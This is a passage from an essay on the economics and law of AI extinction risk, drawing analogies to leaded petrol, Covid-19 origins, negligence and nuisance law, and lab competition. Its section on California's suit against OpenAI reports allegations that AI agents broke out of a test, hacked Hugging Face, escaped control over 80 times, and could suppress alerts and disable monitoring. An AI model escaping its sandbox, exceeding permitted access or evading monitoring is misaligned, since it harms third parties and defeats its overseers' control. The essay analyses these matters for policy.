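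The first known victims were the workers who made the additive. Over five days in October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a lead plant in Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered severe poisoning, with tremors and hallucinations. A supervisor said the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Midgley poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. More workers had already died at plants run by General Motors and the chemical company DuPont. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel.

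The companies, which had by then set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell leaded petrol, argued that nothing else would stop engine knock. At a government conference in May 1925, a Standard Oil executive called the additive a gift from heaven. But blending petrol with 10 to 20% alcohol also stopped the knocking, and according to a Commerce Department report printed the week before the conference, two dozen other industrial countries used alcohol fuels. Four months after the conference, the same executive wrote privately to General Motors that blends with benzene worked as well as leaded petrol or better.

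Lead cost only about a cent a gallon, and some later writers accepted that no alternative could compete on cost. Kovarik disagrees, and prices from the time partly support him. Ford, a rival of General Motors, reported that producers could make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. The alcohol in a gallon of blended fuel would then have cost between 1 and 4 cents and replaced some of the petrol. Drivers might have paid a little more or about the same. General Motors and its partners stood to lose much more from a switch to alcohol, because many other firms could make it.

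They also gained control of the evidence. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the safety of leaded petrol. The first contract, from September 1923, let the bureau report its conclusions fairly freely. By June 1924 the bureau had to submit its manuscripts to the company for comment, and two months later the Ethyl Corporation obtained the right to approve them before publication. The bureau released a reassuring report the day after the last of the five Bayway workers died.

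A committee of medical experts then spent about seven months on the question. In January 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might bring slower forms of poisoning and said that research must continue. The industry funded this research. For the next forty years the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, a university professor who was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. He taught that lead in the body was natural and that below a certain level it did no harm. He put that level at 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood for children, whereas American doctors now follow up a child's case at 3.5.

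Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted much of this in April 1925. In a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he said the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. He asked whether the country would listen to scientists or let companies put profit before everything else. He had earlier refused General Motors' invitation to study the additive because the company would not have given him enough independence.

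The challenge eventually came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist outside the field. While trying to calculate the age of the Earth, he kept finding that lead had contaminated his samples. In 1965 he published evidence that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He lost research funding and nearly lost his job.

The carmakers' interests had changed by then. General Motors, which had helped to put lead into petrol, sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust gases, and General Motors wanted to make them with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the company now needed petrol without it. The Ethyl Corporation sued to stop the government's limits on lead and won in 1974, but lost two years later when the full court reheard the case. The average blood lead level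 in young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

Poorer countries took longer to stop using leaded petrol. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, and Algeria became the last to stop in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). The agency estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* reports that the dollar figure comes from a single 2010 study, so we should treat that figure as a rough guide.

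About 68 million young American children had toxic exposure to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987, according to The Nation (2000). *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 each. People born in the late 1960s lost an average of 5.9. The IQ figures include lead from paint and pipes, but petrol was the main source for most of the period, and the study used petrol sales to estimate exposure before 1976.

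Leaded petrol illustrates the externality well, because the companies profited while most of the harm fell on other people's children. It is a poor example of the limit on what a firm can lose, because the harm was slow and nearly certain, and the companies could have paid for some of it. They kept selling lead for decades because nobody made them pay for the harm.

### What AI companies stand to gain and lose

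An AI company that risks causing human extinction has the same problem as the firm in the example, on a much larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic might each be valued at roughly $1 trillion. If a company worth that much takes a 1% risk of causing extinction, its shareholders face an expected loss of $10 billion.

The expected loss to everyone else is far greater. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they set safety policies. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, and a 1% risk of losing them all is an expected loss of $34 trillion. That is 3,400 times the loss the shareholders count, and it excludes people in other countries. A project with this risk that promised the company an extra $20 billion would look attractive to its owners,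 even though it would look terrible to almost everyone else.

This calculation covers only the company's decision and leaves out AI's benefits to its users, which may be enormous. It shows why even a very valuable company has little financial reason to worry about the last few percentage points of risk.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73% of one leading AI company's spending on compute, meaning time on its chips, went on something other than serving paying customers, according to the company's 2026 accounts. A company that spends this way is betting on models it has yet to build, and would lose from a long delay.

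Safety research competes with commercial use and model development for the same chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and the company also states that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. Computing time used to test a model for hidden aims is therefore unavailable for earning revenue or improving the next model.

It is hard to say how much the companies spend on safety. In an economic model, Gan assumes that a company gives 5% of its compute to safety research, 50% to making models more capable and 45% to customers, but the 5% does not come from any company's accounts. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. The following year Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Any such target would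 be hard to enforce, because outsiders struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and some work does both.

In Gan's model, a regulator can require a company to move compute from customers to safety research. Over an 18-month period of rapid progress, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services at that period's average level. This reduces a 25% chance of catastrophe to 14%, provided that the company does much of the safety work early, and a 75% chance to 51%. These numbers depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, so they aren't predictions. But they show how a modest loss to customters might bring a large benefit to everyone, and why a company acting alone would bear the full loss for a small share of that benefit.

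AI safety research, like asteroid defence, also benefits people who don't pay for it. If one company discovers how to keep a superintelligence under control and publishes the method, its rivals can use it without having paid for the research. If it keeps the method secret, a rival may build something dangerous without it. Either way, the company captures only part of the benefit of its work, so we should expect too little of this research even from companies that want to be careful.

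### How much is worth spending

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses Covid-19 as a guide to how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Covid posed a mortality risk of about 0.3% in the United States, and Americans in effect spent nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly by giving up economic activity. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as great a risk over the next decade, so if 4% was reasonable for Covid, a similar share might be reasonable for AI.

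Jones next calculates what people should be willing to pay to avoid a 1% risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten to twenty years, that comes to roughly 5 to 10% of income a year. The calculation counts only the lives of people alive now.

People should pay that much only if the money removes the risk, so Jones builds a model that includes how well spending works. The main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years and that money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. Optimal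 spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's value of a life. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per person. It would reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth only about $33,000. The model probably includes ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year when calculating the cost. The 8.1% average comes from the same equations, so it is probably much too high as well.

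A simpler test avoids this problem. Spending 1% of American GDP, about $290 billion, every year for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. At $10 million a life, that is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. This is about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1%, or a sixtieth if it is 5%, the median answer in the surveys of AI researchers. The annual spending would be nearly a thousand times NASA's budget for planetary defence. The test doesn't address whether anyone could usefully spend that much on AI safety, and nobody has tried.

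Covid is good evidence that people will pay a great deal to avoid death, but much weaker evidence that they will pay for a public good. Someone who stayed at home in 2020 lowered their own chance of catching the virus, so people had a private reason to give up income even before governments told them to. A person who gives $5,000 to AI safety research lowers their own risk by a minute amount and shares the benefit with the whole world. This weakness in the comparison matters more for incentives than for the arithmetic. Jones accepts that the analogy has many limits and doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount to spend on Covid.

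### When the danger is also the source of growth

In Jones's model, AI's arrival and economic growth are givens, and society decides only how much of its income to spend on safety. That would suit an asteroid, since nobody gives up anything valuable by deflecting one. But one of the most obvious ways to reduce the risk from AI is to develop it more slowly, which may delay new medicines and higher incomes.

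Suppose the risky activity in the worked example still earns the firm 50 but also brings benefits of 1,500 to everyone else. The expected loss is still 1,000, so the world now gains 550 overall if the firm goes ahead. A safeguard that costs 200 and removes the danger is still well worth buying for the world, but the firm still saves only 5 by buying it. Growth can therefore change whether we should build AI while leaving safety just as underfunded.

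Suppose instead that the only safeguard is a delay that halves the risk. The delay saves an expected 500, so it is worthwhile if postponing the benefits loses less than 500. People who disagree about AI can then debate how much safer a year's delay would make it. If researchers would learn little in that year, the delay would postpone the benefits for little gain, but even a long delay could be worthwhile if they might learn how to control a superintelligence.

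Adding up expected gains and losses in this way may be too generous to AI, because extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer and extinction can't be undone. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. As *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes it, the growth is worth the danger only if doubling people's income benefits them by nearly the same amount however rich they already are, or if they expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably. Longer lives matter so much because extinction would take away the same kind of benefit. Someone who expects to die of cancer in five years may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse.

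Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model the benefits and danger of AI together. In their main scenario, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year. Even with a risk of about 1%, near the bottom of the range of experts' estimates, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to have the growth without the danger. This figure assumes that money could remove the danger completely, so it doesn't measure what a real safety programme would achieve. But it does show that expecting enormous benefits from AI is no reason to spend less on safety, because the better the future AI could bring, the more people lose if they don't live to see it.

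Jones ends with the companies, whose actions have huge externalities. Without intervention, the result is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some people could be better off without anyone being worse off. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would help with the public good by paying for research that no company has enough reason to fund. It would do less about the externality, because careful and reckless companies with the same number of chips would pay the same amount.

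### Would builders be careful anyway?

The people who run AI companies would die too if AI caused human extinction, so Beck's boomerang effect seems to give them a stronger reason for caution than the makers of leaded petrol had.

Sharing the risk deters the owners less than one might expect. Suppose the loss of 100,000 in the example consists of 10,000 lives worth 10 each, and the firm has ten owners. Their own lives add 100 to what they could lose, so the expected loss they count rises from 5 to 6. Even if they valued their own lives ten times as highly as other people's, it would rise only to 15, and they would still go ahead to gain 50. Sharing the risk does not make them count the other 9,990 people, though they may do so out of decency.

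Competition further weakens a company's motive to stop. If it expects its rivals to build superintelligence anyway, it would give up the profit by stopping and remove only part of the danger to its own staff. Its leaders may conclude that everyone is safer if they keep building, because they trust themselves more than their rivals. They could be right, but the leaders of every company can reason the same way.

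People can also be exposed to a risk they don't believe in. The Bayway supervisor who blamed his workers' madness on overwork had lead poisoning himself, according to a later report. At an AI company, those who find the danger intolerable may resign, as Jacob Coxon did, and leave the decisions to colleagues who are less worried.

A better reason for optimism is that safety can attract customers. Businesses don't want an AI that leaks their data, invents facts or deletes their files, and will pay more for one they can trust. Some of the work that makes a model reliable may also help to control a more powerful one. If the safeguard that costs 20 also attracts customers worth 30, the firm will buy it even if no one asks it to.

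But the firm will choose the safeguards that attract the most customers, and customers mostly pay to avoid harm to themselves. Drivers in the 1920s liked leaded petrol because it gave them more power. In 1985, about ten years after unleaded pumps had appeared across the United States, 40% of the petrol sold there still contained lead. Unleaded petrol spread largely because a clean-air law led carmakers to build engines that needed it. A customer choosing between two AI models has a similarly weak reason to pay extra for a lower chance of human extinction, since one subscription will hardly affect that chance.

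## Blame: who answers for the harm

Customers have little reason to make an AI company careful about extinction, but courts and voters can punish a company they blame. Nobody is to blame for an asteroid's path, so the choice of comparison affects who people think should answer for a disaster, and it may affect how bad they think it is.

### The same harm from two causes

In four experiments reported in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found that people judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. People also rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power, even after reading identical information about the risks. Feelings explained the difference, since the cause had no further effect on judgments once the researchers controlled for how bad people felt about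 the situation.

Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, asked 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, which misfortune they would prefer in each of ten pairs if one of the two had to happen. The misfortunes in each pair had the same outcome, but one had a natural cause and the other an artificial one. In all ten pairs, more people preferred the natural version than the artificial one, though many had no preference.

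| Outcome | Natural cause | Artificial cause | Preferred natural | No preference | Preferred artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rash | Poison ivy | Formaldehyde | 131 | 42 | 9 |
| Electrical burn | Lightning | Power line | 86 | 71 | 28 |
| Lung cancer | Genes | Smoking | 81 | 60 | 44 |
| 30 elderly people die | Heat wave | Carbon monoxide | 79 | 71 | 31 |
| Temporary paralysis | Dart frog | Nerve gas | 71 | 87 | 21 |

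Analyzed individually, 97 of the 185 people had a statistically clear preference for natural causes, and none had one for artificial causes. Chance alone would have produced about nine.

Some of the pairs were poorly matched. For example, people may associate nerve gas with death and find it hard to imagine a mild dose. The lightning question is more convincing, because 127 people thought lightning was scarier and only 27 chose the power line. Most also thought lightning was more unfair, but they still preferred to be burned by it. When a second group of 91 people rated their outrage, 55 felt more about the power line and 16 felt more about the lightning. Outrage may not be the whole explanation, since the preference for natural causes seemed to remain after Rudski and colleagues accounted for it. However, they had only ten pairs to test this with.

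The effect seems to be smaller when people are asked for money. Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues asked what people would pay to prevent or repair various threats to health and the environment (*Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, 1993). People offered significantly more when the cause was human, "though the effect was not large". In a field experiment in the Netherlands, de Zeeuw, Bulte and colleagues also found that people would pay more to correct problems caused by humans (*The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems*, 2004). They called this an outrage effect and found no support for the rival idea that a sense of moral responsibility affects what people will pay.

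Culture may matter too. Siegrist and Berthold (2024) surveyed 531 Germans for *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* and found that people who saw nature as benevolent and humans as disturbing its harmony tended to rate man-made hazards as riskier. The link with natural hazards was weaker. But the two groups of hazards differed in more than their origin. The man-made ones included pesticides and artificial sweeteners, while the natural ones included lightning and falls on mountain hikes.

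### When people learn that people did it

These studies measured opinions. In *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events*, Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2025) instead tested whether the cause of a loss changes what people do next. They recruited 3,031 people online to play two rounds of a game for money, each time with a different stranger.

In each round, each of two players chose a safe or a risky action. The safe action earned $1. The risky one earned $3 if the other player chose the safe action, but if both took the risk, both got nothing. The computer also drew a ball from an urn with 60 green balls and 40 red ones, and a red ball wiped out both players' earnings whatever they had chosen. A player could therefore lose everything because of people's choices, chance, or both. The researchers told everyone the odds, including that about 40% of players took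 the risk.

The people of interest were the 614 who took the risk in the first round and got nothing. Some of them then learned why.

| What they learned about the loss | Share choosing the safe action next time |
|---|---|
| Both players had taken the risk | 45% |
| The cause remained unknown | 32% |
| The ball was red | 24% |
| Both causes were present | 34% |

The gap between 45% and 24% is large and would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. Diekert and colleagues calculate that learning that a loss had a human cause reduced the probability of another human-caused loss from 29.4% to 17.9%.

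The information did not help players plan, because the next round had a new partner, a new ball and the same odds. A player who cared only about future earnings would have ignored it. At the stated odds, taking the risk earned $1.08 on average (a 0.6 × 0.6 chance of $3), while playing safe earned 60 cents. Many players may have preferred the safe choice because they disliked uncertainty, but that reason applied equally whatever had caused the first loss.

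People even paid for this useless knowledge. When the researchers offered to sell the explanation for up to 50 cents, players who had taken the risk and lost bid an average of 7 cents between rounds and 9 cents after the game.

An AI developer would have far more at stake than these players, and would learn something from an accident. The players also had no reason to doubt what they were told about the cause. When people and chance had both contributed, players behaved almost exactly as if they knew nothing about the cause. This result may be the most relevant to real disasters, which often have several causes.

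### Bias or good sense?

Siegrist and Sütterlin call the different reactions to human and natural harm a bias. They are right if the question is how much a bird is worth. Suppose a conservation agency can spend its budget to save either 1,000 birds from oil seeping naturally from the seabed or 500 from a leaking drilling platform. If it chooses the platform because the leak is more infuriating, 500 more birds die.

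But blame can also prevent harm. The owner of a leaking platform may have skipped maintenance, and may be skipping it on other platforms too. If public anger gets the owner fined and the fine prevents a similar spill, then being angrier about the platform than about a natural seep has saved the birds that spill would have killed. Anger at the seep would have saved none, because it leaks at the same rate whatever anyone thinks of it.

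Diekert and colleagues designed their game without this advantage. Players never met the same partner again and could not punish anyone, but the effect remained. People may have learned from ordinary life that they benefit from being more careful after a loss they helped to cause, and carried the habit into a game where it had no benefit.

So the cause of a disaster should change how we try to prevent it, but not how much we would give to prevent it. This supports Max Tegmark's argument that a 10% chance of extinction deserves the same alarm whether it comes from an asteroid or AI. But his comparison leaves out that fines and lawsuits, which are useless against an asteroid, may work on a company. If people react to AI as they do to oil spills, comparing it to an asteroid might make them less angry, though none of these experiments tested that.

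### Covid-19: one illness, two explanations

Covid-19 is a real example of a known harm whose origin is disputed. The virus makes people equally ill whether it first reached humans from an animal or from a laboratory.

Many of the earliest known COVID-19 cases clustered around the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Swabs taken there contained genetic material from both the virus and susceptible species such as raccoon dogs, but nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the same city, collected and experimented on related bat coronaviruses, but nobody has shown that it had this virus, or a close enough relative to have been its source, before the outbreak.

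Official bodies have reached different conclusions, mostly with little confidence.

| Body | Assessment | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies (2023) | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
| US Department of Energy (2023) | Laboratory incident | Low |
| FBI (2023) | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| CIA (January 2025) | Research-related origin more likely | Low |
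| World Health Organization's advisory group (June 2025) | The available evidence favours an animal origin | Cannot exclude a laboratory leak |

The World Health Organization's advisers said they could not settle the matter because China had not supplied information they had asked for, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of the Wuhan laboratories' work and safety procedures.

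The two explanations point to different people. An animal origin would raise questions about wildlife traders and the officials who were supposed to regulate them. A laboratory origin would raise questions about the researchers, their safety rules and their funders, including the US government. The pandemic did not simply arrive in either case, because people chose to sell the animals and to collect the viruses.

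Governments acted on both possibilities without proving either. China banned the trade in wild land animals for food in February 2020. In 2024, the US government issued stricter rules for research that could make dangerous germs more dangerous. President Trump signed an executive order to replace them on 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to take effect. The order ended federal funding for such research in China and other countries with inadequate oversight, paused funding for it elsewhere until a new policy was ready, and allowed the government to cut off violators' life-science grants for up to five years.

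The penalties that followed mostly concerned other conduct. The US health department barred the Wuhan institute from its funding for ten years after the institute failed to hand over records of its experiments. It later barred EcoHealth Alliance, the American non-profit that had passed US grants on to the institute, for five years, mainly for poor monitoring and late reporting. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered China, which took no part in the case, to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment. An appeals court had already dismissed Missouri's claims about how the pandemic began, because American law gives foreign governments immunity from most lawsuits.

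Blaming someone for a disaster requires more evidence than taking steps to prevent another. It would be unfair to punish a laboratory because there is a 30% chance that it started a pandemic. But a 30% chance is more than enough reason to improve laboratory safety, and so is the fact that SARS and foot-and-mouth disease have escaped from laboratories. Even proof that Covid came from the market in Wuhan would not make laboratories safe. People who want to settle who caused the last disaster before they try to prevent the next one are confusing the two questions.

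### Storms, foresight and the law

Niklas Luhmann's distinction between danger and risk has a rough counterpart in law. In England and the United States, someone accused of causing damage can sometimes argue that an *act of God* caused it, meaning a natural event so extraordinary that reasonable care could not have prevented the harm.

Two old British cases show how narrow this defence can be. In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), a landowner had dammed a stream to make ornamental lakes. The heaviest rain in living memory burst the banks, and the water swept away four bridges. The landowner did not have to pay, because the jury found that the lakes had been built and kept with proper care and that nobody could reasonably have anticipated such a flood. In 1917, the House of Lords made a town council in Greenock, Scotland, pay for flood damage to a railway's property. The council had altered the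 course of a stream to build a children's paddling pool, and exceptional rain sent water down the street. The Lords thought that anyone who interferes with a stream must make sure the new channel carries water as well as the old one did, even in very heavy rain.

The defence fails more easily as knowledge improves. Before the Fukushima accident, a 2008 study for TEPCO, the plant's owner, estimated that a tsunami there might reach 15.7 metres. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prepare. A higher court overturned the order in June 2025, finding that they had not had good enough grounds to foresee such a tsunami. The two courts disagreed about what a reasonable executive would have concluded from the same study.

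The usual claim against a maker is *negligence*. The injured person has to show that the maker owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test of what is reasonable, in a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A precaution is reasonable if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*.

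The firm in the earlier worked example would fail this test, because it turned down a safeguard costing 20 that would have cut the expected loss to the world by 500. But a court could make the firm pay for only a small part of the damage, and if the disaster were human extinction, no court would exist to make it pay.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue machines as science fiction and describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, likewise told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI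 of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

California alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed safeguards while testing them, and ran the tests in an environment with exploitable flaws. The complaint says the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, yet in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI allegedly learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says the company has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

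California is suing under its unfair competition law and for *public nuisance*, not for negligence, though most of this sounds like negligence. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the whole community, such as clean air or an open road. A government can bring a nuisance claim to stop a continuing danger without waiting for each victim to sue for damages. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

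California has used nuisance law against manufacturers before. In 2017, a state appeals court largely upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. They settled for $305 million in 2019. The plaintiffs had to prove that the companies knew about the hazard, which may be why California now stresses OpenAI's years of warnings. But the paint was still on people's walls, while OpenAI can say that it has fixed what went wrong in July. The state will therefore probably have to show that the danger continues, which makes the other losses of control it alleges important.

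OpenAI replies that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions or goals.

The complaint about being singled out is fair as a criticism of which companies a state chooses to sue, but it is a poor answer to the charge that the attack was foreseeable, because every lab had identified the problem. It also doesn't help much that other companies may be no more careful. In 1932, Learned Hand considered two coal barges that had sunk in a gale off New Jersey. Their tugs had no working radios, so the crews had missed the weather warnings. Although the gale was natural and few tug companies supplied radios at the time,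 Hand held the tug owners liable for not having them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

OpenAI's better defence would be that it took the precautions that seemed reasonable at the time, and that its critics are judging with hindsight. Nobody outside the company can assess this without the records California says it has not received. These are allegations, and a judge has yet to rule on them.

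### Too many people to blame

California's case is unusually simple in that OpenAI built the models, designed the test and ran it on its own systems, and no customer told the agents to attack anyone. Responsibility for AI is normally spread more widely. Investors pay for the models, chip companies supply the hardware, governments encourage the industry, and users decide what to ask for. After a company releases an open-weight model, one stranger can remove its safeguards and another can misuse the result.

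Comparing AI to cigarettes can make blame look easier to assign than it is, because we picture a tobacco company that knew the truth and hid it. An AI disaster might instead result from many fairly ordinary decisions by different people, each of whom could blame someone else. The leader of a careful company could also argue that a reckless rival would have built the same system a few months later.

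Sharing responsibility does not have to reduce what each party answers for, however. When several wrongdoers cause a single injury, courts can often make any one of them pay for all of it and leave that one to recover the others' shares. A wrongdoer may also be liable even if the harm would have happened anyway. In *Kingston v Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, decided in Wisconsin in 1927, sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court made the railway pay for everything, but suggested that it might not have been liable if the other fire had been natural. On this reasoning, a company cannot excuse itself because a rival would have done the same damage, though it might be excused if a natural event, such as an asteroid impact, would have done so.

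It also makes sense to ask who could have prevented the harm most easily. For a model that escapes during testing, that is clearly the developer. If a user persuades a chatbot to help with a fraud, it may be the user. The answer can change with the kind of harm, even for one company. A month before California's suit, eight other states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares their suits to earlier claims against Meta. According to Boone, these states accuse ChatGPT of hurting children and giving adults dangerous medical advice. In those cases the users made choices too, so OpenAI can more easily dispute who was responsible.

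Investors and governments are harder to hold accountable. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and governments have broad immunity from lawsuits, as Missouri found. Voters can punish their own government, but not one in another country that encouraged a reckless company. Blaming the builder therefore leaves out some of the people whose decisions matter, though it covers those with the most direct control.

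### When blame keeps people quiet

Blame gives people a reason to hide what went wrong. China had little to gain from helping investigators find out whether a Chinese market or a Chinese laboratory had started the pandemic. AI companies have a similar incentive. Bonta supported the case against OpenAI by citing the company's own report that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed this and may advise their clients to investigate less or write less down.

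One answer is to separate learning from punishment. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA. A pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and the law bars its reports on their causes from lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but must prove their case with other evidence.

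Another answer is to make hiding an incident cost a company more than reporting it. Suppose a company expects to pay 30 if it reports an incident, and there is a 20% chance that regulators will find out if it doesn't. Reporting then costs less only if the penalty for concealment is above 150, because 20% of 150 is 30. A government could raise that penalty, reduce the one for honest reports, or pay for more inspectors.

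California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protects employees who raise safety concerns. But a loss of control counts as such an incident mainly when it kills or injures someone. If AI agents break into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the break-in may not count, even though regulators could learn most from such accidents.

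Blame can also bring out information. California says that OpenAI admitted to the 80 losses of control after the state began investigating, and a purely voluntary system might never have produced that number. A company with nothing to fear from regulators has little reason to answer their questions. Aviation combines protected reports with compulsory investigations and lawsuits, and AI will probably need a similar mixture.

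The hardest part may be punishing dangerous conduct that has not yet done much harm. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes research in which 899 people eligible for jury service judged companies whose products had injured someone. People were equally outraged by a company's behaviour whether the injury was mild or severe, but they wanted a harsher punishment when it was severe. That seems fair to the victims, but it means a company that takes a terrible risk and gets lucky will be punished lightly.

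Taking away the profits, as California wants to do, avoids this problem because the penalty does not depend on the damage. The firm in the worked example took its 1% risk to gain 50. If it knew a court would take the 50, it would have no reason to go ahead, even though it could not pay for the disaster. If it had only an even chance of being caught, it would still expect to keep 25, which is more than the 5 it expected to lose, so it would take the risk.

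## Stopping: whether a built threat can be left unbuilt

People can choose not to build a technology, whereas they could only try to deflect or survive an asteroid headed for Earth. Researchers call this choice *technological restraint*, meaning a decision not to develop or deploy something that people could build and that would bring gains.

Many people who work on AI doubt that superintelligence can be left unbuilt. They expect somebody to build it whatever any one company or country decides.

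### The claim that AI is coming anyway

Sam Altman told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer was talking about science, and said its deep truths are found "because it was possible to find them". This claim is more plausible for discoveries than for machines. Physicists came across nuclear fission while studying something else, but the bomb took about $2 billion and more than 100,000 workers, and it was built because a government at war decided to pay for it.

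Amodei makes a much fuller argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". In his view, the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He argued that if one company held back, its competitors would build powerful AI almost as soon, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He could not see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop when AI is worth so much and nobody could enforce an agreement. He described this as a trap in which AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very difficult to restrain it at all.

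The point about the transistor is the weakest. In the same essay, Amodei proposes denying authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment to hold them back for a few years, so that democracies can use their lead to be careful. That could only work if powerful AI depends on factories that few companies know how to build, and David Krueger thinks people can stop AI because of this same dependence. Amodei's point about rivals is much stronger, because if one company stops alone, the others will continue.

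### Five labs

Suppose five labs are trying to build superintelligence, and each adds an independent 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.98 to the power of 5, or 90.4%, so the total risk is 9.6%. If one lab stops, the other four still produce a risk of 7.8%, and the risk falls to zero only if all five stop.

The leader of any one lab can therefore truthfully say that about four-fifths of the danger would exist without that lab. All five can say this at once, even though their labs together produce the whole 9.6%. So AI looks like a threat that arrives from the position of any one lab, although the labs are building it together. Altman and Amodei are right that one company's restraint would leave most of the risk in place, and Krueger, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people could remove the risk.

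How much good a lab does by leaving also depends on how the others respond.

| What the labs do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All five continue at 2% each | 9.6% |
| One leaves and the other four carry on as before | 7.8% |
| One leaves and the others speed up, raising their risk to 3% each | 11.5% |
| One leaves and the others become more careful, at 1% each | 3.9% |
| One stays at 2% and persuades the others to come down to 1.5% each | 7.7% |
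| All five stop | 0% |

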